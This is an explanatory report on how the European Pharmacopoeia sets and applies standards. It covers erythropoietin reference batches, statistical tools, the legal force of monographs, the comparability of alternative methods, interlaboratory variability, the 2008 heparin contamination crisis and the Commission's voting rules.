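Until the mid-2010s the European Pharmacopoeia had a single erythropoietin standard for every test. The third batch got its value in 2006 from tests in live mice. Laboratories used it to measure the strength of medicines, also in mice, and for physicochemical tests, which examine the molecule itself without using animals.

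The same stock served both purposes, so the physicochemical tests helped to use it up. Each time it ran out, laboratories had to calibrate a new batch on more mice. *Establishment of the Ph. Eur. erythropoietin chemical reference substance batch 1* describes the solution, a separate standard for the physicochemical tests alone. These tests require a typical sample of the hormone for comparison, but not a figure for its strength.

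*Establishment of the Ph. Eur. erythropoietin chemical reference substance batch 1* (2015) reports a collaborative study that compared the candidate with the existing standard, which had been calibrated using mice. Three of the methods used were already in the monograph. Capillary zone electrophoresis separates variants of the hormone in an electric field. Gel electrophoresis with immunoblotting sorts proteins by size, then uses antibodies to pick out the hormone. Peptide mapping cuts the protein into pieces and compares their pattern. In all three, the candidate was essentially identical to the old standard.

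The study also tried the candidate with two methods that the Pharmacopoeia was considering for a revised monograph, a test for oxidised forms of the hormone and a map of its sugar chains. The data were not good enough to show that the candidate was suitable for these methods, and the Commission adopted it for the three established methods only. A standard can therefore be valid for only some of the tests on a substance.

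The mouse tests still needed their own new batch. Seven laboratories in Europe, the United States and South America tested the candidate, some in mice with normal red blood cell counts and some in mice with raised ones. In November 2014 the Commission adopted it as batch 4, with a strength of 13,000 International Units per vial, for the mouse tests only. The study also confirmed the strength of batch 3, which is good evidence that the unit did not shift between batches 3 and 4, though it cannot rule out an earlier shift.

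The physicochemical standard lasted about eight years, and the Commission adopted its replacement in 2023. Laboratories did not have to measure the replacement's strength in mice, because the tests it is used for do not use a strength value. However, the EDQM now has to make, monitor and replace two erythropoietin standards, and a laboratory that uses the wrong one has no valid result.

### CombiStats: the same arithmetic in every laboratory

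Two laboratories with the same standard and the same readings can still report different strengths, because a biological test requires a good deal of statistics. An invented example shows the simplest version. The analyst gives three groups of mice 10, 20 and 40 units of the standard and three other groups the same labelled doses of the medicine, then measures a response:

| Dose | Response to the standard | Response to the medicine |
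|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 30 | 33 |
| 20 units | 40 | 43 |
| 40 units | 50 | 53 |

Each doubling of the dose adds 10 to the response. The medicine's responses are 3 higher than the reference standard's at every dose, the same increase as 0.3 of a doubling. Its strength is therefore 2^0.3, or about 1.23, times its labelled strength.

This calculation requires the two lines to be parallel. If the medicine had given 33, 40 and 47, it would have looked stronger than the standard at the low dose and weaker at the high one. No single ratio would then describe its strength, and the test would be invalid. Because real data are noisy, the analyst also has to decide whether the lines are parallel enough, whether a straight line fits and what to do with a mouse that barely responded. Different choices, or different software, can produce different results from the same readings.

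The EDQM addresses this with CombiStats, a program for the statistical analysis of biological tests. The EDQM calls it a recognised reference tool that helps laboratories to accept one another's data and results. In 2023 it issued 960 licences to users in 34 European countries and 34 others. Wide use does not show that the program is correct, but shared software makes a disagreement much easier to investigate. If two laboratories run the same program with the same settings and still disagree, the difference must lie in their readings. The program cannot correct a badly run experiment. A fault in the program, like an error in a standard's assigned content, would affect all its users at once, and their results would still agree with one another.

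### How much work this takes, and what happens when a standard runs out

About four in five of the reference standards the EDQM released in 2024 and 2025 were replacement batches for existing standards. Its monthly announcements add up to 56 new standards and 221 replacements for 2024, and 48 new standards and 194 replacements for 2025. In January 2026 it released three new standards and 17 replacements, according to the EDQM (2026). With more than 3,100 standards in the catalogue and about 200 replacements a year, an average batch lasts roughly 15 years. Batches of popular standards probably run out sooner. The caffeine standard, for example, had reached its fifth batch by September 2024.

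The EDQM also makes standards for the WHO. In 2023 it looked after 212 chemical standards for the *International Pharmacopoeia* and 24 for antibiotics.

Most vials cost €79, though some cost much more. In September 2024 a new standard for golimumab, an antibody used against arthritis, went on sale at €375. Only the official standard counts in a dispute, so users cannot simply turn to another supplier when stock runs low. The EDQM therefore reserves the right to limit how much each user can buy.

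Immunoglobulin, the antibodies from donated blood, can include some that attack the red blood cells of patients with blood group A or B. The Pharmacopoeia limits these antibodies, and the test for them needs a positive control, which should react, and a negative control, which should not. By June 2024 the official negative control was running out early. The EDQM restricted it to official laboratories and manufacturers of plasma medicines, at no more than one unit a month each, which limited how often they could run the test with a fresh official vial. It expected a new batch by the end of the year. The quota was still in force in October, according to the EDQM's *7 new Ph. Eur. reference standard and 19 replacement batches released* (2024). The EDQM lifted it on 22 July 2025, after the Commission had adopted the replacement.

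## What makes a monograph binding, and may a laboratory use another method?

Companies have to follow the European Pharmacopoeia because governments have undertaken to make them do so. In Article 1(b) of the 1964 convention, the parties promise to take "the necessary measures" to make adopted monographs the official standards in their own countries. The treaty binds only the parties, so a tablet maker in Lyon or Ankara has to follow the monographs because its own country's law requires it. The EDQM itself cannot fine a manufacturer or take a medicine off the market.

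The Council of Europe convention has no procedure for opting out of a single text. The Commission adopts a monograph only if every delegation that votes is in favour, so a state can block a text by voting against it, but a state that does not vote is still bound. A party can leave the convention on six months' notice, but the list of parties shows no departures since the treaty entered into force in May 1974.

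### What EU law adds

All 27 EU members are parties to the convention, and EU law gives the same standards a second legal basis. The current EU directive, from 2001, lists the evidence a company must submit to the licensing authority when it wants to sell a medicine. The directive's consolidated text on EUR-Lex (2019) also defines a homeopathic medicine as one made by a procedure in the European Pharmacopoeia or, failing that, in an official national pharmacopoeia.

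The EU has just adopted a replacement for this law. The European Parliament gave final approval on 25 November 2026, and the new directive and an accompanying regulation will enter into force on 23 December. Most provisions will apply from December 2028, according to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), a notice from a research network for children's medicines. In the meantime, governments have to update their national laws.

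The final compromise text of the reform, the Council of the European Union's *Directive on the Union code relating to medicinal products for human use* (2026), appears to leave the Pharmacopoeia's position unchanged. EU governments received the text in February. (The Council of the European Union represents those governments and is separate from the Council of Europe.) The text's annex on authorisation files still cites a 1986 directive and uses a former name of the EMA, so the drafters probably carried the annex over from older law.

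Under that annex, all the Pharmacopoeia's monographs and general chapters apply to the part of the file on quality. An applicant must describe its test procedures in enough detail for others to repeat them at an authority's request. If a procedure comes from the Pharmacopoeia, a reference to the text replaces the description. Where relevant, the applicant must also use the Pharmacopoeia's reference standards. An EDQM certificate for an ingredient replaces the corresponding data if the ingredient's maker confirms in writing that it has not changed its process since the certificate was issued. The annex also sets a default limit of 5% either way for finished medicines at the time of manufacture, the range used in the invented tablet example.

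A monograph is only a minimum, however. If a company makes a substance by a route that may leave an impurity the monograph doesn't control, it has to declare the impurity, set a limit for it and describe a suitable test. An authority that finds a monograph insufficient can ask even a company that meets it for a better specification, and must then inform the body responsible for the pharmacopoeia.

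The annex refers to the Pharmacopoeia without naming an edition, so EU legislators don't have to vote again each time the Commission revises a text on glycerol. Repeated votes could be slow, since the reform of the directive took more than three years.

The United Kingdom shows how the two legal bases differ. It ratified the convention in 1970 and did not renounce it when it left the EU, so it remains one of the 12 non-EU states bound by it. The new directive will not apply in Great Britain (Northern Ireland has special arrangements), but the convention still requires the British government to make each new monograph an official standard.

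### One date for everyone

Under Article 4(3) of the convention, a committee of delegations from the parties sets the deadline for applying each technical decision. Without a common date, the same batch could pass in France under the old text and fail in Germany under the new one.

From Issue 13.1 onwards, users have nine months instead of six between the publication of a text and the date it becomes binding, according to the EDQM's *Ph. Eur. publication schedule evolves to better meet users’ needs* (2025). The EDQM published that issue in April 2026, and its new and revised texts apply from January 2027. A laboratory can use the extra time to rewrite its procedures, train staff and order any new reference standards.

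The longer gap also means that an improved test takes three months longer to become compulsory. Corrections of errors still have a much earlier deadline. Hornbeck reports that the online edition labels each text as in force or not yet in force. A laboratory in December 2026 needs to check the label, because it can already read two issues that are not yet binding.

### Comply with everything, but test only what is needed

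Under the European Pharmacopoeia's *General notices* (2010), statements in a monograph are mandatory unless the text indicates otherwise, and those containing the word "should" are advice. A general chapter becomes mandatory when a monograph refers to it, unless the reference is only for information. If the wording is in doubt, the English and French versions prevail, so a company cannot rely on a translation into another language.

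A medicine has to comply for its whole shelf life. In the invented dispute between the two laboratories, the tablets may have deteriorated in transit. That would explain the result, but the tablets would still be non-compliant if they were within their expiry date.

Complying with every requirement does not mean performing every test, as the EDQM tells users today. A manufacturer can instead rely on studies that validate the manufacturing process and on checks during production. For example, if a maker of raltegravir potassium has years of data showing that its process leaves almost no inorganic residue, it may be able to stop burning a sample of every batch to weigh the ash. But if a government laboratory later runs the ash test and a batch exceeds the limit, that batch fails regardless of the process data.

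Testing less can even be safer. Authorities may allow a manufacturer to release a sterile medicine based on its sterilisation records instead of a test on the finished vials. Suppose that 1% of the vials in a large batch are contaminated and the laboratory tests 20 of them. The chance that all 20 are clean is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so the test would usually miss the contamination. If the steriliser never reached the required temperature, the records would show it.

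The General Notices also specify how to compare a result with a limit. The analyst first rounds the result to the same number of significant figures as the limit. With a lower limit of 98.0%, a result of 97.96% rounds to 98.0% and passes, while 97.94% rounds to 97.9% and fails.

### The rule on alternative methods

A laboratory may prefer another method because it owns a newer instrument that takes ten minutes instead of an hour, or because it wants one procedure for Europe and the United States. The General Notices allow an alternative method if the competent authority, usually the body that licenses the medicine, agrees. The method must also allow an "unequivocal decision" as to whether the sample would have met the standard under the official method.

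The second condition is that the alternative method must leave no doubt about which side of the limit the official result would fall on. The method may work on a completely different principle, and its results may differ slightly from the official ones.

The first condition seems unusual. According to a 2020 article in Pharmaceutical Technology, no other pharmacopoeia or regulator is known to require approval before a laboratory can replace a pharmacopoeial method. The EDQM does not give this approval and says that doing so is not its role.

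Some alternatives need no such demonstration. The European, US and Japanese pharmacopoeias have harmonised certain general chapters. Where the European text describes the versions as interchangeable, a sample that passes under the US or Japanese version also passes in Europe, although the European text is authoritative in a dispute.

Using the official method takes less work. The Pharmacopoeia's methods have already been validated, meaning that studies have shown they measure what they should, and the General Notices do not normally require an analyst to repeat those studies. An analyst who prefers another method has to validate it and then show that it is comparable to the official one.

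### How to show that two methods are comparable

For decades the rule came with little guidance on what evidence would satisfy an authority. The Commission addressed this in June 2023 by adopting general chapter 5.27, on the comparability of alternative analytical procedures. The chapter is for information only, and users may take other approaches, according to the EDQM's *New general chapter on comparability of alternative analytical procedures* (2023). It lists what a laboratory needs before it starts a comparison. The laboratory then has to show that the alternative meets its own performance criteria, as *New Ph. Eur. Chapter Comparability of Alternative Analytical Procedures* describes. The user remains responsible and must document the outcome "to the satisfaction of the competent authority", in the words of the 2022 draft quoted in *How to Demonstrate Comparability of Analytical Procedures*.

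An invented example shows what such a study might involve. A company wants to replace the official assay of raltegravir potassium with a faster one. It decides in advance that the two methods may differ by at most 0.5 percentage points on average, and then tests six batches with both:

| Batch | Official method | Fast method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.4% | 99.5% | +0.1 |
| 2 | 100.1% | 99.9% | −0.2 |
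| 3 | 99.0% | 99.3% | +0.3 |
| 4 | 99.7% | 99.7% | 0.0 |
| 5 | 100.3% | 100.5% | +0.2 |
| 6 | 99.2% | 99.4% | +0.2 |

The average difference is +0.1 points. Six batches are a small sample, so the company also calculates a 90% confidence interval, which runs from about −0.05 to +0.25. The whole interval lies inside the margin of ±0.5, so the methods agree well enough by the company's own criterion. The company had to set the margin before seeing the data, because otherwise it could have chosen one to fit the results.

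All six batches in the example are good, so they don't show whether the fast method would catch a bad one. If the fast method fails to separate the drug from one impurity, a batch with 97.2% drug and 1.2% of that impurity would fail the official assay at 97.2% but pass the fast one at 98.4%. The company therefore needs to include samples that should fail, such as ones it has spiked with known impurities or degraded with heat.

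Even a sound method cannot reliably classify batches near the limit. The two methods differ by as much as 0.3 points in the table, so a laboratory that gets 98.1% from the fast method cannot tell whether the official result would be 98.0% or 97.8%. The practical solution is to use the fast method for clear cases and run the official assay on any batch within, say, half a point of a limit.

The alternative method must also remain comparable to the official one for as long as the company uses it. If the Commission revises the official method to catch a new impurity, or if the company changes its own column, the old study may no longer be valid.

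### Why only one method decides

When a company and an authority disagree, the Pharmacopoeia's methods are "alone authoritative". Suppose a government laboratory runs the official assay on a batch of raltegravir potassium and gets 97.6%, below the limit of 98.0%. The company replies with a result of 98.3% from its own method. The batch still fails, even though the authority approved that method years ago. The company can argue that the laboratory ran the official method badly, perhaps with an outdated batch of the reference standard or without a valid system suitability test. It can also ask for the test to be repeated, but only with the official method.

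Without this rule, companies could choose whichever method favoured their batch. If five respectable methods each read high or low by an independent amount, typically 0.4 percentage points, a batch with a true content of 97.6% would have about a 19% chance of passing any given one. A company that could try all five and present the best result would have about a 65% chance of passing, without falsifying anything. With one official method, the chance stays at 19%, however many other results the company presents.

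The same rule protects the company. A sound batch with a true content of 98.4% would fail at least one of the five methods about half the time, so an authority free to choose among them could reject many sound batches.

Under the General Notices, the limits for content apply to results from the method in the assay section. A chromatography result of 98.8% for diclofenac sodium is not a failure, because the Commission set the lower limit of 99.0% for the assay's titration.

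Many new medicines have no monograph, and so no official method for settling a dispute. A government laboratory would then naturally use the company's own procedure, which the company had to describe in the authorisation file so that others could repeat it.

The method that decides a dispute is not necessarily the most accurate one available. A more specific method than the diclofenac titration might give a more accurate result, but the titration would still prevail. Anyone who thinks the titration gives the wrong answer has to persuade the Commission to revise the monograph, and a revision published now would not become binding for another nine months.

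## How closely do laboratories agree, and what do the shared tests miss?

Letting one method decide is fair only if different laboratories get nearly the same result from it. Statisticians express repeatability and reproducibility as standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely results scatter. The reproducibility SD combines the scatter within one laboratory with the lasting differences between laboratories:

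(reproducibility SD)² = (repeatability SD)² + (between-laboratory SD)²

In an invented example, many laboratories assay the same batch of raltegravir potassium. Results within each laboratory have a standard deviation (SD) of 0.3 percentage points, and the laboratories' long-run averages have an SD of 0.8. The reproducibility SD, which combines the two, is √(0.09 + 0.64), or 0.85 points. Two results from the same laboratory would rarely differ by more than 0.8 points, but two from different laboratories could differ by 2 points even if neither made a mistake. If the batch really contains 98.5% and the lower limit is 98.0%, about one laboratory in four would fail it.

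### Proficiency tests

A proficiency test shows a laboratory where it stands in that scatter. The organiser sends identical samples to many laboratories and turns each result into a z-score:

z = (laboratory's result − assigned value) / SD that the organiser allows

By convention, a score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, a score below −3 or above 3 is unsatisfactory, and anything in between is questionable. The laboratory with the damp home-made standard, which measured 101.1% for a batch at 99.1%, would score 2.5 if the organiser allowed an SD of 0.8. The laboratory could not have found this error by repeating its own assays. According to WHO (2020), the exercise covers everything from receiving and storing the samples to calculating and copying out the results, so it can also catch typing mistakes.

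The score is only as reliable as the assigned value. Eurachem, a European network of analytical chemists, explains in its leaflet *Understanding PT performance assessment* that the organiser can set this value independently of the participants or derive it from their results. If the value comes from their results, a laboratory scores well by agreeing with the others, so an error in an official standard that they all use would not show up in anyone's z-score.

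The EDQM runs a proficiency scheme mainly to keep results from official medicines control laboratories comparable. Laboratories in that network take part free, and others pay. In 2023 the scheme ran six studies of physical and chemical methods, including liquid chromatography, titration and water measurement, with an average of 95 laboratories in each. It also ran five studies of biological methods, such as measuring the strength of the clotting protein factor VIII, with an average of 21 (EDQM's *A European Scheme Open to the General European OMCLs Network*). Neither that document nor the EDQM's annual report gives the spread of the results or the share that were unsatisfactory, so we know that Europe's laboratories regularly check their agreement but not how closely they agree. The EDQM also helps the WHO with a similar scheme, in which laboratories test blind samples and the results stay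 confidential (WHO's *Health products policy and standards*). Confidentiality probably makes laboratories more willing to take part, but it also keeps the evidence from the public.

*Proficiency and Interlaboratory Variability in the Determination of Phthalate and DINCH Biomarkers* gives figures from a neighbouring field. It covers 28 laboratories that measured traces of plasticisers in urine for an EU project and went through four rounds of proficiency tests in 18 months. Their performance improved substantially, especially after the first round, and by the end an average of 90% of results were satisfactory. The spread between laboratories averaged 24% for the easier substances and 43% for the harder ones.

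The spread fell to 17% and 26% when only the laboratories that consistently did well were counted. The researchers take this as a clear sign that the programme worked, but leaving out the weak laboratories narrows the spread even if nobody has improved. The gains from round to round are better evidence, though some of the improvement may have had other causes because there was no comparison group of laboratories outside the programme. The percentages don't apply to medicines, because a few billionths of a gram in urine are much harder to measure than 100 mg in a tablet.

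### Chemical and biological tests

Chemical assays can be very consistent. In *Ionisable substances chromatography*, a study of a new method for three painkillers, two laboratories each measured every drug nine times over three weeks. The relative SD (the SD as a percentage of the average) was between 0.98% and 2.09% in one laboratory and between 0.66% and 1.60% in the other. The researchers describe this as high reproducibility, but the figures measure only the spread within each laboratory. Two laboratories can both be this consistent and still get results 3% apart, as in the invented tablet dispute.

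Tests on living cells scatter far more. *Methodological Validation and Inter-Laboratory Comparison of Microneutralization Assay* covers a test for antibodies that block AAV9, a virus that some gene therapies use as a carrier. The result is a titre, which is how far the analyst can dilute a patient's blood sample before it stops blocking the virus. Three laboratories used the same method, and the spread of repeated tests within each ranged from 18% to 59%. (Neither this method nor the painkiller method comes from a pharmacopoeia.)

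The laboratories also differed from one another in a consistent way. Each had a low and a high control sample, with an accepted range of titres for each. The first two rows below give the middle of each range. The third row divides the high control's value by the low control's, treating the low control as if it were a shared reference standard.

| | Laboratory 1 | Laboratory 2 | Laboratory 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
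| Low control | 68 | 70 | 148 |
| High control | 766 | 566 | 1,242 |
| High control / low control | 11.3 | 8.1 | 8.4 |

For the high control, the highest laboratory result is 2.2 times the lowest. After the division, the gap falls to a factor of 1.4. Most of laboratory 3's difference was a constant factor that affected both samples, and a shared standard cancels that kind of error but does little about random scatter. Three laboratories and two samples are very little evidence, and the calculation assumes that all three laboratories used the same control materials.

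Some tests of biological strength are more precise. *Establishment and validation of a method for determining anti-Xa factor potency* describes a test of enoxaparin, a blood thinner, that measures how strongly the drug blocks one clotting enzyme. Six repeat measurements had a relative SD below 2%, as did six more by a second analyst on a different day. These results come from a single laboratory, but they suggest that the scatter in other biological tests comes mostly from using cells or animals, and that tests with purified enzymes can be nearly as precise as chemical ones.

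None of these studies is a controlled test of a common standard's effect. Such a test would send the same samples to two groups of laboratories, give only one group the official method and standard, and compare how much the results vary within each group. The case for shared standards therefore rests mostly on the arithmetic of cancelling errors and on comparisons like the one in the table.

Shared standards can also divide laboratories into two groups that agree internally but not with each other. The United States and the WHO each had a unit for heparin, the older blood thinner from which manufacturers make enoxaparin. According to *The US regulatory and pharmacopeia response to the global heparin contamination crisis* (Szajek, Chess and colleagues, 2016), the two units came to differ by 10% over 30 years as reference materials improved and the assay changed. The contamination crisis was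 a much worse failure, in which laboratories everywhere could follow the official tests, agree with one another and pass a dangerous product.

### How contaminated heparin passed its tests

Doctors give heparin to prevent blood clots, for example before heart surgery and dialysis. Manufacturers extract it from pig intestines. In China, small workshops do the first extraction, traders called consolidators mix the output of many workshops, and factories refine the mixture into the active ingredient. In the years after the crisis, more than half of the world's finished heparin products still contained Chinese material, according to *Food and Drug Administration* (2010), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

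Heparin is a mixture of sugar chains that vary in length and in the sulfate groups attached to them. Chemists cannot fully sequence these chains, so regulators controlled the drug mainly by testing how well a sample delayed clotting, compared with a known heparin. Devlin, Mycroft-West and colleagues (2019) point out in *Tools for the Quality Control of Pharmaceutical Heparin* that this approach assumes anything else in the sample would lower its strength.

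An invented example shows when the assumption fails. Pure heparin has a strength of 180 units per milligram, and the lower limit is 150. If someone replaces a fifth of the heparin with starch, the strength drops to 144 units and the batch fails. If the replacement also delays clotting, with a strength of 60 units per milligram, the mixture measures 144 + 12 = 156 units and passes. The reference standard is genuine heparin, but comparing the batch with it doesn't reveal the fraud because the test measures only delayed clotting, which both substances cause.

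The real adulterant was oversulfated chondroitin sulfate (OSCS). Chondroitin sulfate is a cheap natural product that people take for arthritis, and somebody had chemically added sulfate groups to it until it resembled heparin and delayed clotting. OSCS cost nearly 100 times less to make than heparin, according to *Why is the Heparin Case Study Important?*, a 2012 briefing from the American charity Pew.

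Patients' reactions revealed the problem. On 4 January 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received its first report of severe allergic reactions in people on dialysis. Investigators at first suspected a medical device, but within days the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) linked the reactions to heparin from the company Baxter, which recalled nine batches on 17 January.

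Baxter soon wanted to recall almost all of its heparin, but it supplied about half of the American market, so the FDA persuaded it to wait until the other large supplier could produce more. Meanwhile, doctors who had only Baxter's product were told to use the lowest dose they could and give it slowly. Baxter widened the recall on 29 February. The available tests could not tell bad batches from good ones, so the company could not withdraw only the bad ones and keep selling the rest.

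The FDA and outside scientists turned to methods that examine the molecule itself, including nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which records a signal from each kind of hydrogen atom in a molecule. OSCS gives a distinctive signal that genuine heparin lacks. By late February the FDA could separate good batches from bad ones, and on 6 March it published its screening methods. On 17 March, 73 days after the first report, it named the contaminant. In *Oversulfated Chondroitin Sulfate is a major contaminant in Heparin*, Guerrini, Beccati and colleagues (2008) describe how they examined the suspect batches with several independent high-resolution techniques, then confirmed the result by matching the contaminant to OSCS they had made themselves.

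The evidence that OSCS caused the reactions is strong. A research team found OSCS in all 13 suspect batches it tested, and showed that it sets off a chain of chemical reactions in human plasma that releases substances known to widen blood vessels (HealthDay's *Heparin Contaminant Activates Contact System*). The CDC compared 21 dialysis centres that had reported reactions with 23 that had not. The study's abstract, reprinted by the Saudi FDA, gives the heparin batch for 54 reactions, and in 52 of them the patient had received a contaminated batch.

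Companies later tested samples they had kept and found OSCS in raw heparin from as early as May 2006. Contaminated material had presumably been passing the official tests for about 20 months before anybody noticed.

### How many people it harmed

The number of deaths is uncertain. The FDA's *Information on Adverse Event Reports and Heparin* lists 246 reported deaths of patients who had received heparin between January 2007 and May 2008. In 149 of them, the patient had allergic symptoms or low blood pressure. The figures for all of 2006 were 55 and 3. But 238 of the 246 reports reached the agency after the start of 2008, so publicity probably accounts for part of the increase. The FDA also warned that the symptoms were not necessarily the cause of death.

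The agency then examined 94 of the deaths individually. It judged that heparin had probably caused three, but it didn't know whether those three patients had received contaminated heparin. GAO found that only 13 of the 94 reports gave a batch number, and many of the patients had already been very ill. Later papers state the toll with more confidence than the FDA's records support. *Heparins Sourced From Bovine and Porcine Mucosa Gain Exclusive Monographs* gives 81 deaths and 785 reports of serious reactions, and Devlin and colleagues put the deaths in North America above 100.

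Millions of American patients probably received contaminated heparin in 2007 and 2008, according to *Contaminated Heparin and Outcomes after Cardiac Surgery* (Kaiser, Ben Abdallah and colleagues, 2014). Most of them evidently had no severe reaction, which helps explain why the contamination went unnoticed for so long.

By March 2008 at least ten countries had found OSCS in their heparin, but only the United States and Germany had seen an increase in reactions, so patients' reactions did not reveal the contamination elsewhere. Europe mostly used heparins with shorter chains, which patients usually receive under the skin, whereas American doctors tended to inject a large dose quickly into a vein. In one Brazilian hospital, where OSCS made up about 5% of the drug, no patient reacted, and laboratory work showed that this version of the contaminant did not set off the harmful chain of reactions.

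### How the monographs changed

The US Pharmacopeia revised its heparin monograph in three stages. The first took effect on publication, 18 June 2008 (USP, *Heparin Monograph Revision*, 2008). The second became official on 1 October 2009, according to PharmTech.

| Date | Main changes to the US monograph |
|---|---|
| June 2008 | NMR and capillary electrophoresis (separation in an electric field) to confirm that the sample is heparin and to detect OSCS |
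| October 2009 | Tests on two purified clotting enzymes replace the old clotting test; a form of liquid chromatography replaces capillary electrophoresis; tighter limits on impurities |
| 2014 | Limits on the length of the chains; tighter limits on leftover protein and genetic material |

The change from capillary electrophoresis to chromatography was partly meant to improve agreement between laboratories. Devlin and colleagues write that capillary electrophoresis had poor reproducibility and that chromatography needed less specialised training. As an emergency method, capillary electrophoresis had been quick to introduce and good enough to find OSCS, but not every factory could run it reliably.

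NMR raised a similar worry, because few factory technicians could interpret a full spectrum of heparin. The Pharmacopeia's experts wrote a simplified procedure and tried it on 31 samples before relying on it. The technician finds five groups of signals that belong to heparin and checks that certain other regions of the spectrum are empty. According to Szajek and colleagues, the current chromatography can detect OSCS at 0.1% of the sample, a fiftieth of the concentration in the Brazilian hospital's heparin.

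Europe responded alongside the United States. On 19 and 20 June 2008 the US Pharmacopeia, the EDQM and Britain's National Institute for Biological Standards and Control held a joint meeting on heparin in Strasbourg (Medical Xpress (2008)). Many other pharmacopoeias also added NMR and capillary electrophoresis to their heparin monographs. From 2008 to 2014 the American, European and Japanese pharmacopoeias worked to align their monographs. Their methods for identity, strength and impurities are now largely the same, although the limits still differ slightly.

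### Accidents and adversaries

A monograph's tests usually target the impurities that its writers expect from the known ways of making the drug. They may miss an unexpected substance, even if everyone is honest.

Fraud makes this problem worse because an adulterer can read the monograph. Suppose a set of tests would stop 99 of every 100 possible adulterants. That protects well against accidents, but someone who privately runs the published tests on 100 candidates has about a 63% chance of finding at least one that passes, and can then sell it by the tonne. The makers of OSCS needed a cheap substance that looked like heparin and delayed clotting, and the official test showed which of heparin's effects they had to imitate.

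Nobody has identified them, so it is unproven whether they chose it that way. The FDA believes the motive was money. *Crude Heparin Preparations Unveil the Presence of Structurally Diverse Oversulfated Contaminants* concludes from chemical analysis that somebody added the contaminants on purpose, early in production. Other researchers have suggested that whoever did it knew in advance how OSCS affects clotting. Pew connects the fraud to a pig disease that made heparin scarce, and the price of heparin then more than doubled between May and November 2007. The shortage and price rise may explain why contamination grew, but they cannot explain the contaminated samples from 2006.

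GAO groups the heparin case with that of melamine, an industrial chemical that turned up in American pet food. Common protein tests measure nitrogen, so melamine, which contains a lot of it, registers as protein.

Pharmacopoeias cannot simply keep their tests secret. A manufacturer has to know a test to make sure its batches will pass, and it would be unfair to settle disputes with a method that one side is not allowed to run.

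The alternative is to make the published tests harder to pass all at once. A fake heparin now has to match the real one in structure, electric charge, chain length and effect on two separate enzymes. Szajek and colleagues, whose article had financial support from the US Pharmacopeia, ask whether another contaminant could get past the new monograph and answer, "We do not think so". Devlin and colleagues are less confident, because much of the new screening specifically targets OSCS. They would rather compare a sample's whole spectrum with a library of spectra from genuine heparins, so that anything unusual stands out even if no one has seen it before.

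*Quantitative Analysis of Impurities in Unfractionated Heparin of Bovine Origin* gives the doubters some support. In the chromatography that separates OSCS well, heparin from cattle leaves the column at the same time as heparin from pigs. That test alone would not reveal if one were swapped for the other, though another test in the monograph might. Europe and North America switched mainly to pig heparin because of mad cow disease, and approved American heparin comes from pigs.

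### What the monograph depends on

The Pharmacopoeia's general rules forbid more than any single test can detect, so a product can pass its own monograph and still break the general rules on impurities, as the fludrocortisone batch did. These rules let an authority reject an adulterated batch once somebody has found the adulterant, but they don't help anyone find it.

Inspectors can look for what the tests miss, but before 2008 almost nobody was inspecting heparin production in China. The FDA inspected no Chinese heparin firm in the 20 months before the crisis. It had approved the Chinese factory that supplied Baxter without visiting it, partly because it had confused the factory with another one in its database. Baxter had bought from the factory since 2004 but did not audit it until 2007. The Chinese drug authority probably did not supervise the factory either, because China classified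 it as a chemical plant.

FDA inspectors visited the factory after the crisis and found its checks on incoming raw materials inadequate. They also met obstacles that no laboratory method could have removed. Two of the consolidators refused them full access, but the FDA recorded both visits as needing no action and took none. China refused to let the FDA run a criminal investigation there and denied that the contamination had happened in China, so the original source is still unknown.

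Tests that a manufacturer cannot predict are another defence. Europe's official laboratories run some of these tests outside the monographs. In 2023, according to the EDQM, 29 of them tried to identify an unknown substance in a sample, and 14 contributed more than 300 results on suspected illegal products for athletes. The network has also run "fingerprint" studies, which group samples of an ingredient by their chemical patterns, including one on the active ingredient tadalafil, which treats erectile dysfunction. The same approach might have shown that some heparin batches differed from the rest, long before anyone knew of OSCS. In the United States, FDA staff had tested 141 samples of imported heparin by June 2010 and found OSCS in three, one of them after the crisis was officially over.

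Finally, authorities can change the tests quickly. The first American revision took effect 93 days after the FDA named the contaminant. A routine European text takes longer than that just to become binding after publication. The wait was six months before Issue 13.1 and is nine months from that issue onwards. The drawback of moving quickly was that the earliest screening methods were imprecise. The US health department later acknowledged this and said the methods had probably marked some good batches as suspect, which matters when a drug is already scarce.

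The wave of heparin reactions ended before the monograph changed in June 2008, although Szajek and colleagues credit the new monograph with ending it. The FDA's count of deaths with allergic symptoms or low blood pressure fell from 32 in January to 10 in March and 4 in April, and by April reports of reactions were also back to their usual level. The recalls probably caused most of the decline. From mid-March the FDA also tested heparin at the border, unless the importer had already agreed to test it, using much the same methods that the Pharmacopeia later made official.

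## Who decides what the Pharmacopoeia says, and who pays for it?

The European Pharmacopoeia Commission must agree on revisions like those that followed the heparin crisis. Each member state appoints a delegation of up to three people and the same number of alternates, chosen for their expertise. Every delegation has one vote, so Malta's vote counts as much as Germany's.

Under Article 7 of the Council of Europe's 1964 convention, a technical decision passes only if no delegation votes against it and more than half of all delegations entitled to sit vote in favour. Technical decisions include the order in which experts prepare the monographs. With 39 member states, at least 20 must vote in favour. A monograph could therefore pass with the other 19 delegations absent, but a single vote against would block it even if the other 38 delegations supported it.

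Other decisions need three-quarters of the votes cast, and the EU casts 27 votes in place of its members. If everybody votes, a proposal needs 30 of the 39 votes, so the EU needs the support of three other states, and the 12 states outside the EU can pass nothing without it. The parties have promised to renegotiate the voting rules at any party's request if a single party ever holds the required majority alone. This could plausibly happen, since the EU would have exactly 30 votes if three of the 12 joined.

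The Commission now meets three times a year, in private, in Strasbourg; the convention requires at least two meetings. Members elect the chair by secret ballot with a two-thirds majority, and the chair does not belong to any delegation while in office. The committee that sets the deadlines for new texts also oversees the Commission and must approve any decision that is neither technical nor procedural. It has no say over the content of monographs, so a health minister who objects to one can only act through the national delegation.

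### How a text gets written

The delegates decide what goes on the work programme and appoint experts to do the drafting, since they meet three times a year and cannot write all of the roughly 2,500 monographs themselves. The EDQM says there are more than 800 of these experts, in over 60 groups. They come from licensing authorities, official medicines control laboratories, inspectorates, universities and the pharmaceutical and chemical industries.

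A text usually starts with a request, for example from a national authority that wants a revision. The EDQM's staff assess these requests and also propose new items. The expert group then needs data on real batches of the medicine, which only its manufacturers are likely to have in quantity. A vacancy notice on the job site Impactpool, apparently for one of the EDQM's drafting posts, mentions batch data and validation reports as the material that staff and experts work from. Meanwhile, the EDQM obtains samples, and its laboratory studies them and prepares any reference standards the new text will need.

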